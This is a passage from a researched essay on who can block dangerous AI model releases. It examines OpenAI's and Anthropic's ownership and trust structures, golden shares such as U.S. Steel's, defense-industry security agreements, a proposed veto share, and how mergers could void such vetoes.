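OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a listing in June 2026 and could go public in 2027 or sooner, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). Selling shares wouldn't by itself weaken the Foundation's right to appoint directors, because that right is attached to the Class N stock and doesn't depend on the size of the Foundation's stake.

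Shareholders could remove directors somewhat more easily if the Foundation's stake shrank. Suppose each share has one vote and removal takes two-thirds of all votes. When the Foundation owned 26%, removing a director against its wishes took about 90% of the other shareholders' votes. Not For Private Gain calculates that new investment may have reduced its stake to 22.3%, which would lower that figure to 86%. If the stake fell to 10%, the figure would be 74%. Investors would still struggle to reach these levels, and even if they did, they could remove only three of the company's nine directors a year. They would have no power over the committee, whose members serve on the nonprofit's board.

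OpenAI would probably qualify as a controlled company under stock exchange rules, since the Foundation chooses its whole board. But it could not use the main exemptions for such companies, because it has promised the states that a majority of its directors will be independent and that it will have independent audit, pay and nominations committees. The company's own board, however, decides who counts as independent.

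A bigger risk is that the Foundation agrees to weaker terms to make the shares easier to sell. Investors could pay less for a company whose parent can block its best product, and the Foundation, as a large shareholder, would bear part of the loss. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N powers and the committee's contract will survive the listing. California is entitled to a copy of that contract, but the public hasn't seen it. OpenAI will probably have to describe the contract in the documents it gives investors, who will want to know who can stop a release.

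## Can a trust hold the power instead? The case of Anthropic

Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The seven founders together hold a majority of the votes on most other matters. Unlike the founder of the example company, they can't vote out the trust's directors for opposing a release. But the trust only chooses directors; it doesn't approve models. The founders may also be able to overrule it if the company's employees agree.

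This structure took effect with Anthropic's stock market listing. Anthropic priced the shares at $83 each on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026) and announced two days later that the sale had closed (Anthropic, 2026).

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's October 2026 registration statement describes five classes of common stock. The "general vote" in the table covers most matters that shareholders decide, including the three board seats that the trust doesn't fill.

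| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
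| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Class F separates votes from ownership more completely than ordinary high-vote shares. The founder of the example company has to keep about 9% of the equity to hold a majority of the votes, whereas the single Class F share carries its majority however little of Anthropic the founders own. Each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80% of that stake. According to Lichtenberg, a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over Class F. The remaining 2% would be worth about $400 million.

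The founders can use this power only if a majority of those remaining, currently four of the seven, agree on how Class F should vote. If no majority agrees, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the other shareholders could decide the matter.

The share ends after 90 days with fewer than three founders at the company, so five of the seven would have to leave first. As founders leave, a smaller group can direct the 50.1%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, need the support of two other founders today, but would need none if only one other founder remained.

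### How the founders' share differs from Palantir's

Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes before the listing. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that the company wanted to insulate its leaders from outside shareholders. A month later, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* named Palantir, a data analysis company, as the model for the voting structure. The News International's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) also says the model is Palantir's separation of votes from economic interest.

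Palantir's 2020 listing documents gave its three founders, Peter Thiel, Alex Karp and Stephen Cohen, a special class of shares, also called Class F, with a variable number of votes. If the founders sell ordinary shares, Class F gains enough votes to bring their total back to just under half of the vote, as long as they and their affiliates together keep at least 100 million shares. The founders can exclude some of their shares from this calculation, which can take their total above half.

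Anthropic's special share alone gives its founders 50.1% of the vote, and their Class A shares add to that. Because of the trust, they vote on only three of the seven board seats. Palantir has no equivalent trust, so its founders vote on every seat, though they would have less power than Anthropic's founders if both groups voted on the whole board. If Anthropic had copied Palantir without keeping the trust, its founders could have replaced any director who opposed a release.

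### Who chooses the trustees

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who worked on the trust, explains its original design. The trust would first elect one of five directors, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, reviewed whether the trust had elected a majority as promised and answered "Kinda." A vacancy that began in May then left the trust's appointees without a majority for months.

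The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote. Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them indefinitely. The founders have no vote on trustees, but the trust must give advance notice of an appointment to the board's nominating and governance committee, which includes Daniela Amodei.

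One of Anthropic's founders sits on the committee that is told about new trustees in advance. Anthropic put her there by using Nasdaq's exemption for controlled companies, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. The company qualifies because the trust elects most of the board, so the trust's own power allows a founder onto the committee. Advance notice gives her time to argue against a candidate, but not a veto.

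Zinner also notes that one of the trust's four board seats needs an additional approval. If the approval didn't come and the seat stayed empty, the trust would lose its majority again.

### Can the trust block decisions?

Accounts of the trust's powers differ. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article published just before the filing, says the trust can block important decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company and choose directors.

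The idea of a blocking power may come from the trust's right to advance notice of certain actions. The pre-listing certificate that loops describes required Anthropic to warn the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an earlier version gave the trust five calendar days' warning before a sale or transfer of stock with at least half of the votes. With that warning, the trustees could ask their directors to stop the plan or replace directors who supported it, but the directors would be the ones to block it.

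A right to notice before a model transfer probably doesn't cover an ordinary release. Customers who use Claude over the internet never receive the model itself, so Anthropic could launch a new version without transferring anything. The trustees would then depend on the directors or the company to tell them about a dispute.

### A disputed release, step by step

Suppose Dario Amodei wants to release a model that the board's safety and risk committee considers too dangerous. According to Sharma, Amodei is one of two officers who have the final say on the company's risk assessments, so he would help decide whether the evidence supports the release he wants.

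The safety and risk committee helps oversee this work. Its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust appears to have put both on the board, which makes them harder for the founders to remove than most safety directors. They can question management, ask for more tests and take their objections to the full board, but their oversight role doesn't include the power to refuse a release. Even if a company rule gave the committee that power, Delaware's default voting rules would require both members to agree before using it.

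The full board can stop the model's release. If all seven directors attend, a resolution needs four votes, so all four of the trust's directors would have to oppose the chief executive. If one of them voted the other way or one of their seats were empty, the release would go ahead.

The board has more power when the case for a release relies heavily on the risks that other developers already pose, because the company's rules then require the board's explicit approval and management has to win a majority. A three-three tie would stop the release, unless the chief executive, Amodei, still had a tie-breaking vote after the listing. He could then approve the model himself, provided he had no conflict of interest.

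If the board approves the model, the trustees can't reverse its decision. They can remove the Class T directors who voted for it and elect others who might withdraw the model. This threat is strong if the trustees hear about the disagreement a month before launch, but of little use if they read about it in the news, especially if the model has already helped someone carry out an attack.

If the trust's four directors outvoted Amodei and stopped the release, the founders could replace the three directors they elect, but they would still lose four to three. Enlarging the board wouldn't help them, because the filing gives the trust a majority of the authorized seats, not a fixed number. The founders might have enough votes to abolish the safety and risk committee through a bylaw, unless the certificate prevents it. That would make it harder for the directors to get information, but the four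 could still vote together on the full board.

The trust therefore protects a majority of the board better than it protects the committee. Giving the committee a written power to refuse releases would add a veto, because management would need two directors' approval instead of being free to proceed unless four objected. But if one of the trust's directors sided with the three elected by the founders, those four could normally replace the committee's members.

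### Can founders and employees overrule the trust?

The automatic class vote on changes to Class T helps protect the trust, but there are two ways around it. The terms of the share could let other shareholders override the trust, or the trust agreement, which governs the trustees, could let outsiders change the trust without the trustees' approval.

Descriptions of Anthropic's arrangements differ partly because they concern different documents and dates. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found that, under the old certificate, Class T would last until the trust chose to convert it, and that Anthropic could not take away its holder's powers. In October, loops also found no override in the certificate and concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which wasn't public. The 2023 article on the Harvard forum describes an override that would let a large enough majority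 of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early forum post, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked, because shareholders could apparently overrule or end it on terms that outsiders couldn't check. The published description didn't make clear whether a small group of large investors could realistically reach the required majority.

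The October filing's cover page only partly supports Mowshowitz's reading that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. It says employees vote on limited matters but doesn't list them. Popular AI describes those matters as specified protections. These accounts suggest that Class E protects the trust from the founders, who would need the employees' votes as well as their own 50.1% to change the protected terms.

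On that reading, the trust is secure against the people who run Anthropic only if the founders are divided or enough employees refuse to join them. Much depends on how large a majority of employees the change requires. A simple majority would be much easier to get during a crisis than three-quarters, and a waiting period would give people time to calm down.

Employees could be good guardians of the trust because they know more about the models than public investors do, and many joined Anthropic because they cared about safety. But they also depend on management for their jobs and may own stock that would lose value if the company held back its best product. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. Anthropic's trust could face similar pressure if its directors dismissed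 Dario Amodei over a release, and Anthropic's employees, unlike OpenAI's, might be able to use formal votes.

Such a vote could influence the trust even if the founders never won one. Trustees who expected to lose might tell their directors to compromise, and outsiders would never learn that the override had mattered.

The trust may also have made promises about how it uses its share. The pre-listing certificate referred to a voting agreement, which wasn't public either. loops raises the possibility that this agreement required the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. A promise to accept candidates from management, for example, would weaken the trust without any amendment to Class T. Anthropic could answer much of this criticism by publishing both agreements in full, including any changes made for the listing.

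### What happens after the founders leave

Once Class F ends, the Class A shareholders will control the general vote and elect the three directors the founders now choose. The trust will still elect the other four. Class T has no expiration date, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after enough founders have left.

According to KSL, the board will also become staggered, with directors split into three groups of similar size. Staggered terms slow a hostile buyer, and the company has long warned about powerful AI falling into the wrong hands.

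While the trust keeps its majority, the staggered terms add little protection against a takeover, because a buyer with every Class A share could elect only three of the seven directors, whether that took one year or three. The terms matter much more if Class T also disappears. Seven directors would divide into groups of two, two and three, so a buyer would have to win two annual elections to get a majority. The usual rule against removing staggered directors without cause would stop the buyer from replacing them sooner.

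Anthropic has planned for that possibility. The filing describes its provisions as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose even if someone with no commitment to the mission gained control of Class T. But those provisions don't require directors to refuse a dangerous model, so they are a poor substitute for trustees who can replace the board.

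### The case for the design, and its critics

Anthropic justifies Class F in its filing by saying its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. Investors who wanted faster releases couldn't force out founders who preferred to wait. Earlier, Anthropic presented the trust as a way to adapt its governance to the unusual challenges of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society.

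The two parts of the design can work well together, because the founders can resist impatient investors and the trust's directors can stop the founders if they become reckless. The trustees also have an advantage over the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in the company it oversees. Class T has no economic rights, so the trust loses no money when its directors delay a model.

Public investors lose almost all influence in return. According to the filing, they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. That may help if they would otherwise demand unsafe releases, but it also stops them from helping a safety committee against the founders. Even if holders of 90% of the Class A shares thought Anthropic was taking too many risks, they would lose every general vote in which a majority of the founders disagreed with them.

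The trust's independence doesn't guarantee that it will focus on the danger from AI. Mowshowitz says it looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs have impressive records in health, national security, economics and physics, but none is mainly known for research on AI safety. Paul Christiano, an original trustee who is mainly known for that research, served until 2024 and is now on OpenAI's safety committee.

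Trustees need to know which directors can judge safety tests and when to get outside advice, but they don't need to run the tests themselves. People from other fields may be better at resisting AI researchers' assumptions. However, a trustee who understands company boards but not AI might choose a respected executive as a director who finds it hard to challenge Anthropic's scientists.

Anthropic can also face commercial pressure without a shareholder vote. Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% of the company and Google's at 13.4%, both in Class N shares, which have no general vote. But suppliers have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay. Anthropic had contractual commitments of about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 30. Zinner doesn't claim that any supplier has used its rights to push for a release, and Anthropic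 raised enough money to cover those payments. Still, directors considering a long delay would have to take into account payments that neither the founders' votes nor the trust can cancel.

### What older foundations did with their power

Two older companies show how foundations and trusts have used this kind of control. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish charity, owns about 28% of the drug maker Novo Nordisk and controls about 77% of its votes through an investment company. In 2025, when Novo Nordisk was losing ground to Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, the foundation wanted to replace more of the board than the board had proposed.

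The two sides couldn't agree. In October the chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors announced that they would leave. Less than four weeks later, shareholders elected a new board led by Lars Rebien Sørensen, who also chaired the foundation. The controlling foundation had replaced the company's board leadership despite the public dispute.

Anthropic's trust could act faster because it doesn't need a general shareholder vote to change its four directors. But the Danish case is better evidence that a foundation can act than that it will act for safety, because the foundation was responding to poor business results that threatened the value of its main investment. Anthropic's trustees might have to remove directors whose decision to release a model was making the company richer. Sørensen's two jobs also made the foundation less separate from the company, much as shared directors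 do at OpenAI.

The Hershey Trust's record raises the opposite concern, that a trust will give up its control. In 2002 the trust held about 77% of the votes in the chocolate maker Hershey Foods for the benefit of a school for disadvantaged children. The trustees tried to sell the company because more than half of the school's endowment was in Hershey stock and they wanted to diversify.

Residents of Hershey, Pennsylvania, feared for the town's jobs and protested. The state's attorney general went to court, and in early September a judge temporarily barred the trust from agreeing to a sale without court approval. Later that month the trustees voted 10 to 7 to reject a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing gum maker Wrigley.

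The Hershey trustees had a reasonable financial argument for selling, and no founder had pressured them to do it. Anthropic's trust doesn't have the same motive, because its share pays nothing and it has no investment to diversify. Its trustees could still decide in good faith that their power had become unnecessary, or that giving up some of it would help the company raise money. Making trustees independent of the founders also makes the trustees' mistakes harder to correct.

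At Hershey, a state official could intervene because the trust was a charity. It is less clear who could do so at Anthropic. In 2023 the trust agreement allowed the trust to be enforced by the company and by groups of shareholders who had held enough stock for long enough. If those terms still apply, the clearest right to sue would belong to the company that the trust is meant to check and to investors who might profit from a release. A member of the public who thought the trustees had neglected their purpose might have no way to sue.

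## Would a golden share or a government agreement hold better?

Anthropic's trust can replace directors, but it can't block a model directly. A golden share could give an outsider that power. The holder of a golden share, which is often a single share, can veto specified decisions whatever the other shareholders want, but can't run the company. The company's certificate of incorporation lists those decisions and bars any change to the list without the holder's consent.

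Governments hold the best-known golden shares, though a charity or foundation can hold one too. If a company ignores a private holder's veto, the holder can only sue. A government can also withhold contracts, permits and licenses, so its veto is harder to ignore, but it can also abuse the veto more easily.

### One share against an owner with every vote

The US government's golden share in U.S. Steel binds a more powerful owner than the founder of the example company. Nippon Steel, a Japanese steelmaker, bought all of U.S. Steel's ordinary stock in June 2025 but still needs the government's consent to close a mill.

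The government got the share through its power over foreign takeovers. Section 721 of the Defense Production Act lets a federal committee review these deals and set conditions to protect national security. President Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025. President Trump ordered a new review and approved the purchase in June, after the companies signed a national security agreement that included the share.

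The share is a single Class G preferred share ("G" for gold), which the government can't sell and which has no economic value, according to media reports cited by Cravath, a law firm. Nippon wanted its powers to end after three or four years, but officials insisted that they last forever, The Daily Upside reports. Some of the protections do have end dates. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* quotes the June 2025 certificate, under which U.S. Steel needs consent to:

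- change its certificate, with a narrow exception
- change its name, or move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or its legal home out of the United States
- reduce or delay promised investments
- close, idle or sell its Granite City plant before June 18, 2027, or any other production site before June 18, 2035
- depart from the government's recommendations on trade cases
- make a material purchase of an American competitor or a competitor of its suppliers
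- charge less, on average over six months, than 85% of a published market price for steel
- take direct financial help from the Japanese government, with some exceptions
- cut employees' base pay before June 18, 2030
- make material changes to where it gets raw materials in the United States, unless they are meant to benefit the company or its customers

The clause on prices matters most for a safety veto because it shows that a golden share can cover an everyday business decision and use an outside measurement to define when the holder's rights apply. An AI company's certificate could similarly use a score on a hacking test.

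The ban is also tightly drafted, covering acts done "directly or indirectly by amendment, merger, consolidation or otherwise" and voiding anything done without consent. The Trade Desk's two-thirds rule failed because it lacked such language and covered only amendments.

### Who decides for the government?

While Donald Trump is president, US Steel's charter requires written consent from him, by name, or from his designee. At any other time, the Treasury and Commerce departments decide. The White House told reporters that the share was "not granted to Trump specifically, but to whoever the president is". Spotlight PA (2025) points out, however, that the wording is specific to him. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* contrasts this with ordinary golden shares, which belong to institutions.

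In his *Letter of November 20, 2025*, President Trump told U.S. Steel that he held the golden share. He named two Commerce Department employees, choosing William Kimmitt, a senior official, to exercise some of the share's powers and David Shapiro, a lawyer, to sit on the company's board. Both men serve only while they work for the government, and Trump can replace them sooner. The letter cites a later version of the certificate than the June one, so the list of protected decisions may have changed.

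The government has used the share at least once. In September 2025, U.S. Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs in Granite City, Illinois. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that Trump would use his power to stop it, and U.S. Steel reversed its decision.

Accounts differ on whether this was a veto. A *Harvard Law Review* article, *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, treats it as one and says that 800 workers would soon have been out of work. But U.S. Steel had said it wouldn't lay off any of them, according to the Associated Press' *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision to Stop Processing* (2025), and the White House said it had acted "with the threat" of the share. The share may not have covered the decision, because the certificate makes an exception for temporary idling. The threat still worked,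 and it left no written refusal for a court to review.

### The case for and against the U.S. Steel share

The *Harvard Law Review* article defends the share as legally sound and more flexible than a fixed rule. A company can try to persuade the government not to use its veto, whereas a ban in an ordinary security agreement applies whatever the circumstances. The article also notes that many of the share's terms resemble those in earlier security agreements, and that the government can get a golden share this way only if the company agrees.

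Newsio (2025) reports that David McCall, then president of the United Steelworkers union, objected that Trump "has assumed a startling degree of personal power over a corporation". David Plotinsky, a former Justice Department official who worked on foreign investment, told S&P Global that it was "not normal" for the government to get shares in companies it reviews.

A veto also applies only to the actions on its list. The golden share doesn't stop U.S. Steel from moving jobs to non-union plants, one of the union's main fears, according to Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg Law article. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, said in the article that the share could give the union significant leverage under a consistently pro-union president but was otherwise "a wild card". The union has since bargained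 for its own protections. Its tentative November 2026 contract includes $4.5 billion of investment at plants where it represents the workers, according to WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026).

AI safety directors would face the same uncertainty. A veto that worked under a president who took the danger from AI seriously could become ineffective under a successor who wanted faster releases, even if its wording didn't change.

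### Britain's special shares

The British government made golden shares common in the 1980s, when it sold state-owned companies but wanted to keep foreigners or hostile bidders from taking them over. According to the encyclopedia entry *Golden share*, companies usually create one through their articles of association, the British equivalent of a certificate and bylaws. The articles can limit how much stock any investor may own, or require the golden shareholder's consent to a major sale.

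The government didn't always use its vetoes. It held a special share in the oil company Britoil when BP made a bid for the company in December 1987. Ministers let the takeover go ahead after BP gave assurances about Britoil's future in Scotland. Jaguar's special share was meant to keep any investor from owning more than 15% of the carmaker until the end of 1990, but the government gave up the share in October 1989, and Ford bought the company.

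The government may have been right both times. But a golden share lasts only as long as its holder wants to keep it, and a holder that can waive its rights will face pressure to do so when a lot of money is at stake.

The European Court of Justice limited these shares for a different reason. It held in a series of cases that many of them unlawfully discouraged investors from other countries. In 2002 it ruled against France's share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine, because the government could refuse large shareholdings without precise criteria. In 2003 it ruled against Britain's share in BAA, which owned Heathrow airport, and rejected Britain's argument that the share was just a private arrangement under company law.

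Belgium won its case in 2002. Its shares in two gas companies let a minister oppose decisions about specific strategic assets, such as pipelines. The minister had to meet strict deadlines and give reasons, and the companies could challenge a decision in court.

These rulings are a useful guide to drafting, because the rules that protected investors in Belgium would also protect an AI company from an arbitrary refusal. But they don't apply in Delaware or stop a private foundation from holding a veto.

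### Veto shares in steward-owned companies

Some European companies use a private golden share to stop founders or later owners from selling the company. This is one form of steward-ownership, in which the people who run a company control it but can't treat it as their personal property. These stewards typically hold about 99% of the votes, and a foundation holds the other 1%, with a right to veto a sale of the company or a change to the rules on its purpose and profits. The search engine Ecosia, which spends its profits on climate projects, adopted this structure in 2018 and gave the veto to the Purpose Foundation.

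The foundation's share binds owners who could otherwise outvote it 99 to 1. It costs little to administer because the foundation rarely has to make a decision, so a small staff can hold vetoes over many companies.

But the standard golden share leaves products, prices and hiring to management, and no steward-owned company appears to have extended the veto to product releases. A foundation can easily tell whether someone is trying to sell a company. If its veto covered releases, it would also have to judge, several times a year, whether a model could help a terrorist make a weapon. For that it would need experts, secure access to the evidence and the money to pay for both.

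Thomson Reuters has both a controlling shareholder and a private golden share. The Thomson family's company owns most of Thomson Reuters, and a separate company holds the golden share, called the Founders Share, to protect the Reuters news agency's independence and freedom from bias. The separate company's trustees can use the share against an unwelcome takeover, but they don't approve individual news stories.

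### Directors an owner can't dismiss

The closest working precedent for a safety committee comes from defense contracting. A foreign-owned company must limit its owner's influence to get or keep the American security clearance it needs for classified work. When a foreign owner controls the company, the Defense Department uses two main kinds of agreement.

| | Proxy agreement | Special security agreement |
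|---|---|---|
| Who represents the public interest | Usually three proxy holders, who sit on the board and vote the owner's shares | Outside directors, who must outnumber the owner's representatives |
| Who approves them | The government | The government |
| What the owner can still decide | A few major matters, such as a sale, a merger or bankruptcy | Ordinary business, through its representatives on the board |
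| What the owner may not do | Direct the company's business | See classified information without authorization or influence how the company handles it |

The proxy holders and outside directors must be American citizens with security clearances and no earlier ties to the company or its owner. The owner normally proposes them, but the government can reject its choices.

A safety committee most needs the rule on removing directors. Under the standard special security agreement, the owner can't remove an outside director until the government has approved both the removal and a successor. The founder of the example company can replace all three safety directors in an hour, but under this rule they would keep their seats while officials asked why the founder wanted to remove them.

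The standard form has made an exception to the rule, allowing immediate removal to prevent damage to the company. A founder would want to use this exception and could easily describe a delayed model as damage. A version for AI companies should say that refusing to approve a model doesn't count as damage.

If an owner breaks the agreement, the government can suspend or cancel the company's clearance. Many contractors get most of their revenue from government work, so their owners have a strong reason to comply. The arrangement can also work in a listed company with a controlling shareholder. For example, Leonardo DRS, a Nasdaq-listed defense company majority-owned by its Italian parent, has a special security agreement.

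A proxy agreement goes furthest, because the proxy holders make nearly all business decisions and could refuse to sell a product that the owner wanted to sell. A special security agreement is less drastic, but its outside directors have special responsibility only for classified information and export controls. Neither agreement was designed for deciding whether a product is safe for the public.

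The sanction might also be too weak for an AI company. Suppose the example company earns $1 billion a year from classified contracts and expects $10 billion from a model that its safety committee has refused. The founder could release the model, lose the clearance and still make more money. The threat works better if the company needs the government for something more valuable, such as permission to sell its models at all.

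### Could the government demand a share in an AI company?

Section 721 wouldn't apply to an American founder, because it covers foreign investment. The government would need a new law or something to offer that the founder wanted. Nippon accepted the Class G share because it couldn't buy U.S. Steel without the government's approval.

Without such a law, the public depends heavily on what companies choose to do. Anthropic decided by itself not to widely release Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that no government could have stopped the company from releasing it widely. In its proposal for a federal framework, OpenAI argues that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace of AI.

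American politicians and executives have mostly discussed giving the public a share of AI companies' profits. Sam Altman suggested giving public funds a 5% stake in leading AI companies, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would claim 50% of every "systemically important" AI company (Wu, 2026, *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*).

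Owning stock wouldn't by itself give the government a veto. If the example company issued the government new one-vote shares worth 5% of its equity, the government would have 2.7% of the votes and the founder would still have 51.2%. If the new shares were instead worth 50% of the equity, the government and the founder would each have 34.5% of the votes. The government could then outvote the founder with the support of more than half the public's shares, but it would also own half of the profits from every release.

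The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, calls such stakes "golden shares" and argues that government ownership of technology companies leads to stagnation and cronyism. The stagnation argument applies less to a share that carries a single veto and no right to profits, but cronyism is a concern with both kinds of stake, since a president could approve a friend's model and block a critic's.

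### A golden share for model releases

The model clause let the holder of the Class S share choose the safety committee. A stronger share, which could be called Class V, would let its holder refuse a model directly:

1. There is one Class V share. It pays no dividends, and its holder can't sell it or give it up without a year's public notice.
2. The company may not release a covered model without the holder's written consent. A covered model is one that crosses a danger threshold in tests by an outside evaluator.
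3. The holder has 30 days to decide after it receives the full test results. It can take another 30 days, once, to ask for more evidence. If it hasn't decided by then, the company may release the model.
4. The holder may refuse only because of a serious risk of mass deaths, major damage to essential services or loss of control over the model. It must publish its reasons, except for dangerous details, and may not ask for anything else in return for its consent.
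5. The company may fix a dangerous fault in a released model without consent if it tells the holder the same day.
6. The company may challenge a refusal in the Court of Chancery, but the refusal stands until the court rules.
7. No one may change or escape these rules, by amendment, merger or any other means, without the holder's consent.

With a golden share, the founder couldn't repeal the veto by changing the board, and replacing the safety committee wouldn't affect the shareholder's decision. The certificate's automatic class vote would help protect the share, and the last rule would cover any gaps.

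The U.S. Steel certificate makes acts taken without consent void, but a similar clause would offer less protection here because a court can't recall a downloaded model. The 30-day period therefore also gives the holder time to get a court order before the release.

### Choosing the holder

Each possible holder could make mistakes in both directions.

| Holder | Why it might refuse a safe model | Why it might approve a dangerous one |
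|---|---|---|
| The president | To punish the company or get something from it | To help an ally or beat another country |
| A specialist agency | Officials get blamed for accidents, not delays | Political orders, or staff who want jobs in the industry |
| An industry body | To hold back a competitor | Members want the same leniency for their own models |
| A charity | Too little expertise to be confident | It relies on the founder's money or the company's account of the evidence |

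The president is the worst choice for a power this specific. As Granite City showed, a holder can get its way with a phone call, and an AI company has more to offer a politician than a steel mill does. A president could hint that a release would go more smoothly if the company made its chatbot more favorable to the administration. The certificate's ban on asking for favors would prohibit this, but someone would still have to prove it happened.

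A specialist agency would have more expertise and could see classified evidence about threats. But the president may be able to give it orders or dismiss its leaders.

An industry body may soon be available as a holder. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the leading AI companies are creating a national structure to govern themselves. Such a body would understand the models, but the industry could capture it more easily than any other holder, because its members would be the companies it judged.

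As with a safety contract, a charity is probably the best choice, provided that several unrelated institutions choose its trustees and the company must pay its costs in advance. The trustees could hire their own testers and share evidence with a specialist agency without letting it decide. This would make political misuse harder, although a government could still pressure the trustees.

### Delay and liability

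The share could delay a covered model by up to 60 days, which is expensive in a fast-moving industry. U.S. Steel has a similar problem. Labor experts quoted in Portside say government review makes its plans harder to change. The model's developer could shorten the wait by sharing test results with the share's holder during development. Challenging a refusal in court could take much longer, so the developer might lose most of a model's commercial life if the refusal was wrongful.

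If the holder does nothing, the company can release the model after the deadline. This prevents a disorganized charity from blocking the release by failing to respond, but a founder could exploit it by sending 10,000 pages of results just before a holiday, leaving the holder too little time to review them. Requiring the holder's approval before any release would be safer for the public, but it would be much harder to get a founder to agree to it.

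It's uncertain whether the holder of a golden share would owe duties to the company's shareholders. The holder would have one share and no general vote, so it wouldn't meet Delaware's definition of a controlling stockholder for conflict-of-interest cases. But shareholders could argue that the certificate has given the holder one of the board's powers, and that under section 141(a) it must therefore put the company's long-term value first, as directors must. The holder would reply that it is only using a right attached to its share.

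The certificate could reduce this risk by stating that the holder may put public safety first. Section 102(b)(7) also lets a certificate protect people who exercise the board's powers, like directors themselves, from damages for carelessness.

That protection wouldn't cover claims by outsiders. If the holder approved a model that helped someone poison a water supply, the victims might sue the holder for negligence. They would have trouble proving that it owed them a duty, but the legal costs alone could bankrupt a small charity. Fear of a lawsuit could also make the trustees refuse models they would otherwise approve. The company should therefore agree to cover the holder's legal costs and buy insurance for its trustees, and should not be able to cancel either after the holder refuses a model.

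## How could a founder get round a veto without repealing it?

A founder who can't change the wording of a veto can try to move the company or the model out of its reach, or keep the committee from learning enough to use it. Careful drafting can block most of the legal routes, but the practical ones depend more on how the company works from week to week.

### Merging the company into an empty one

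When one company merges into another, its certificate ceases to exist, along with any veto written into it. Under section 251, in the Delaware Code's *Merger, Consolidation or Conversion* subchapter, a merger normally needs a board resolution and then a majority of all the votes in existence. It doesn't need a separate vote by each class of shares. In the example company, four friendly directors and the founder's 52.6% of the votes are enough to approve a merger.

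Two cases about preferred stock show that whether the holder of a special share can stop this can depend on a few words in the company's certificate of incorporation. In 1989 Time had bought about half of Warner Communications' common stock and wanted to merge the companies. A subsidiary of Chris-Craft Industries held all of Warner's Series B preferred stock, which the merger would turn into Time preferred stock. Warner's certificate required the consent of two-thirds of the Series B shares before the company could harm their holders by changing their rights or amending the certificate.

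Allen (1989), in *Warner Commun. v. CHRIS-CRAFT INDUSTRIES*, held that the subsidiary had no separate vote on the merger. He assumed that the merger would hurt the subsidiary, but found that the harm came from converting the shares, which section 251 allows, and not from amending the certificate. He also noted that Warner's clause closely resembled section 242(b)(2), the source of the automatic class vote. That vote protects the Class S share against amendments but, on this reasoning, not against a merger.

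Avatex tried something similar in 1998. It set up a subsidiary called Xetava, planning to merge into it and then rename it Avatex. The preferred shareholders would have received about 73% of the new common stock and lost their special rights. But their clause covered any harmful amendment or repeal of the certificate "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Veasey (1998), in *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp*, held that these words gave them a vote because the merger would repeal the certificate. Item 5 of the model clause uses similar language for this reason.

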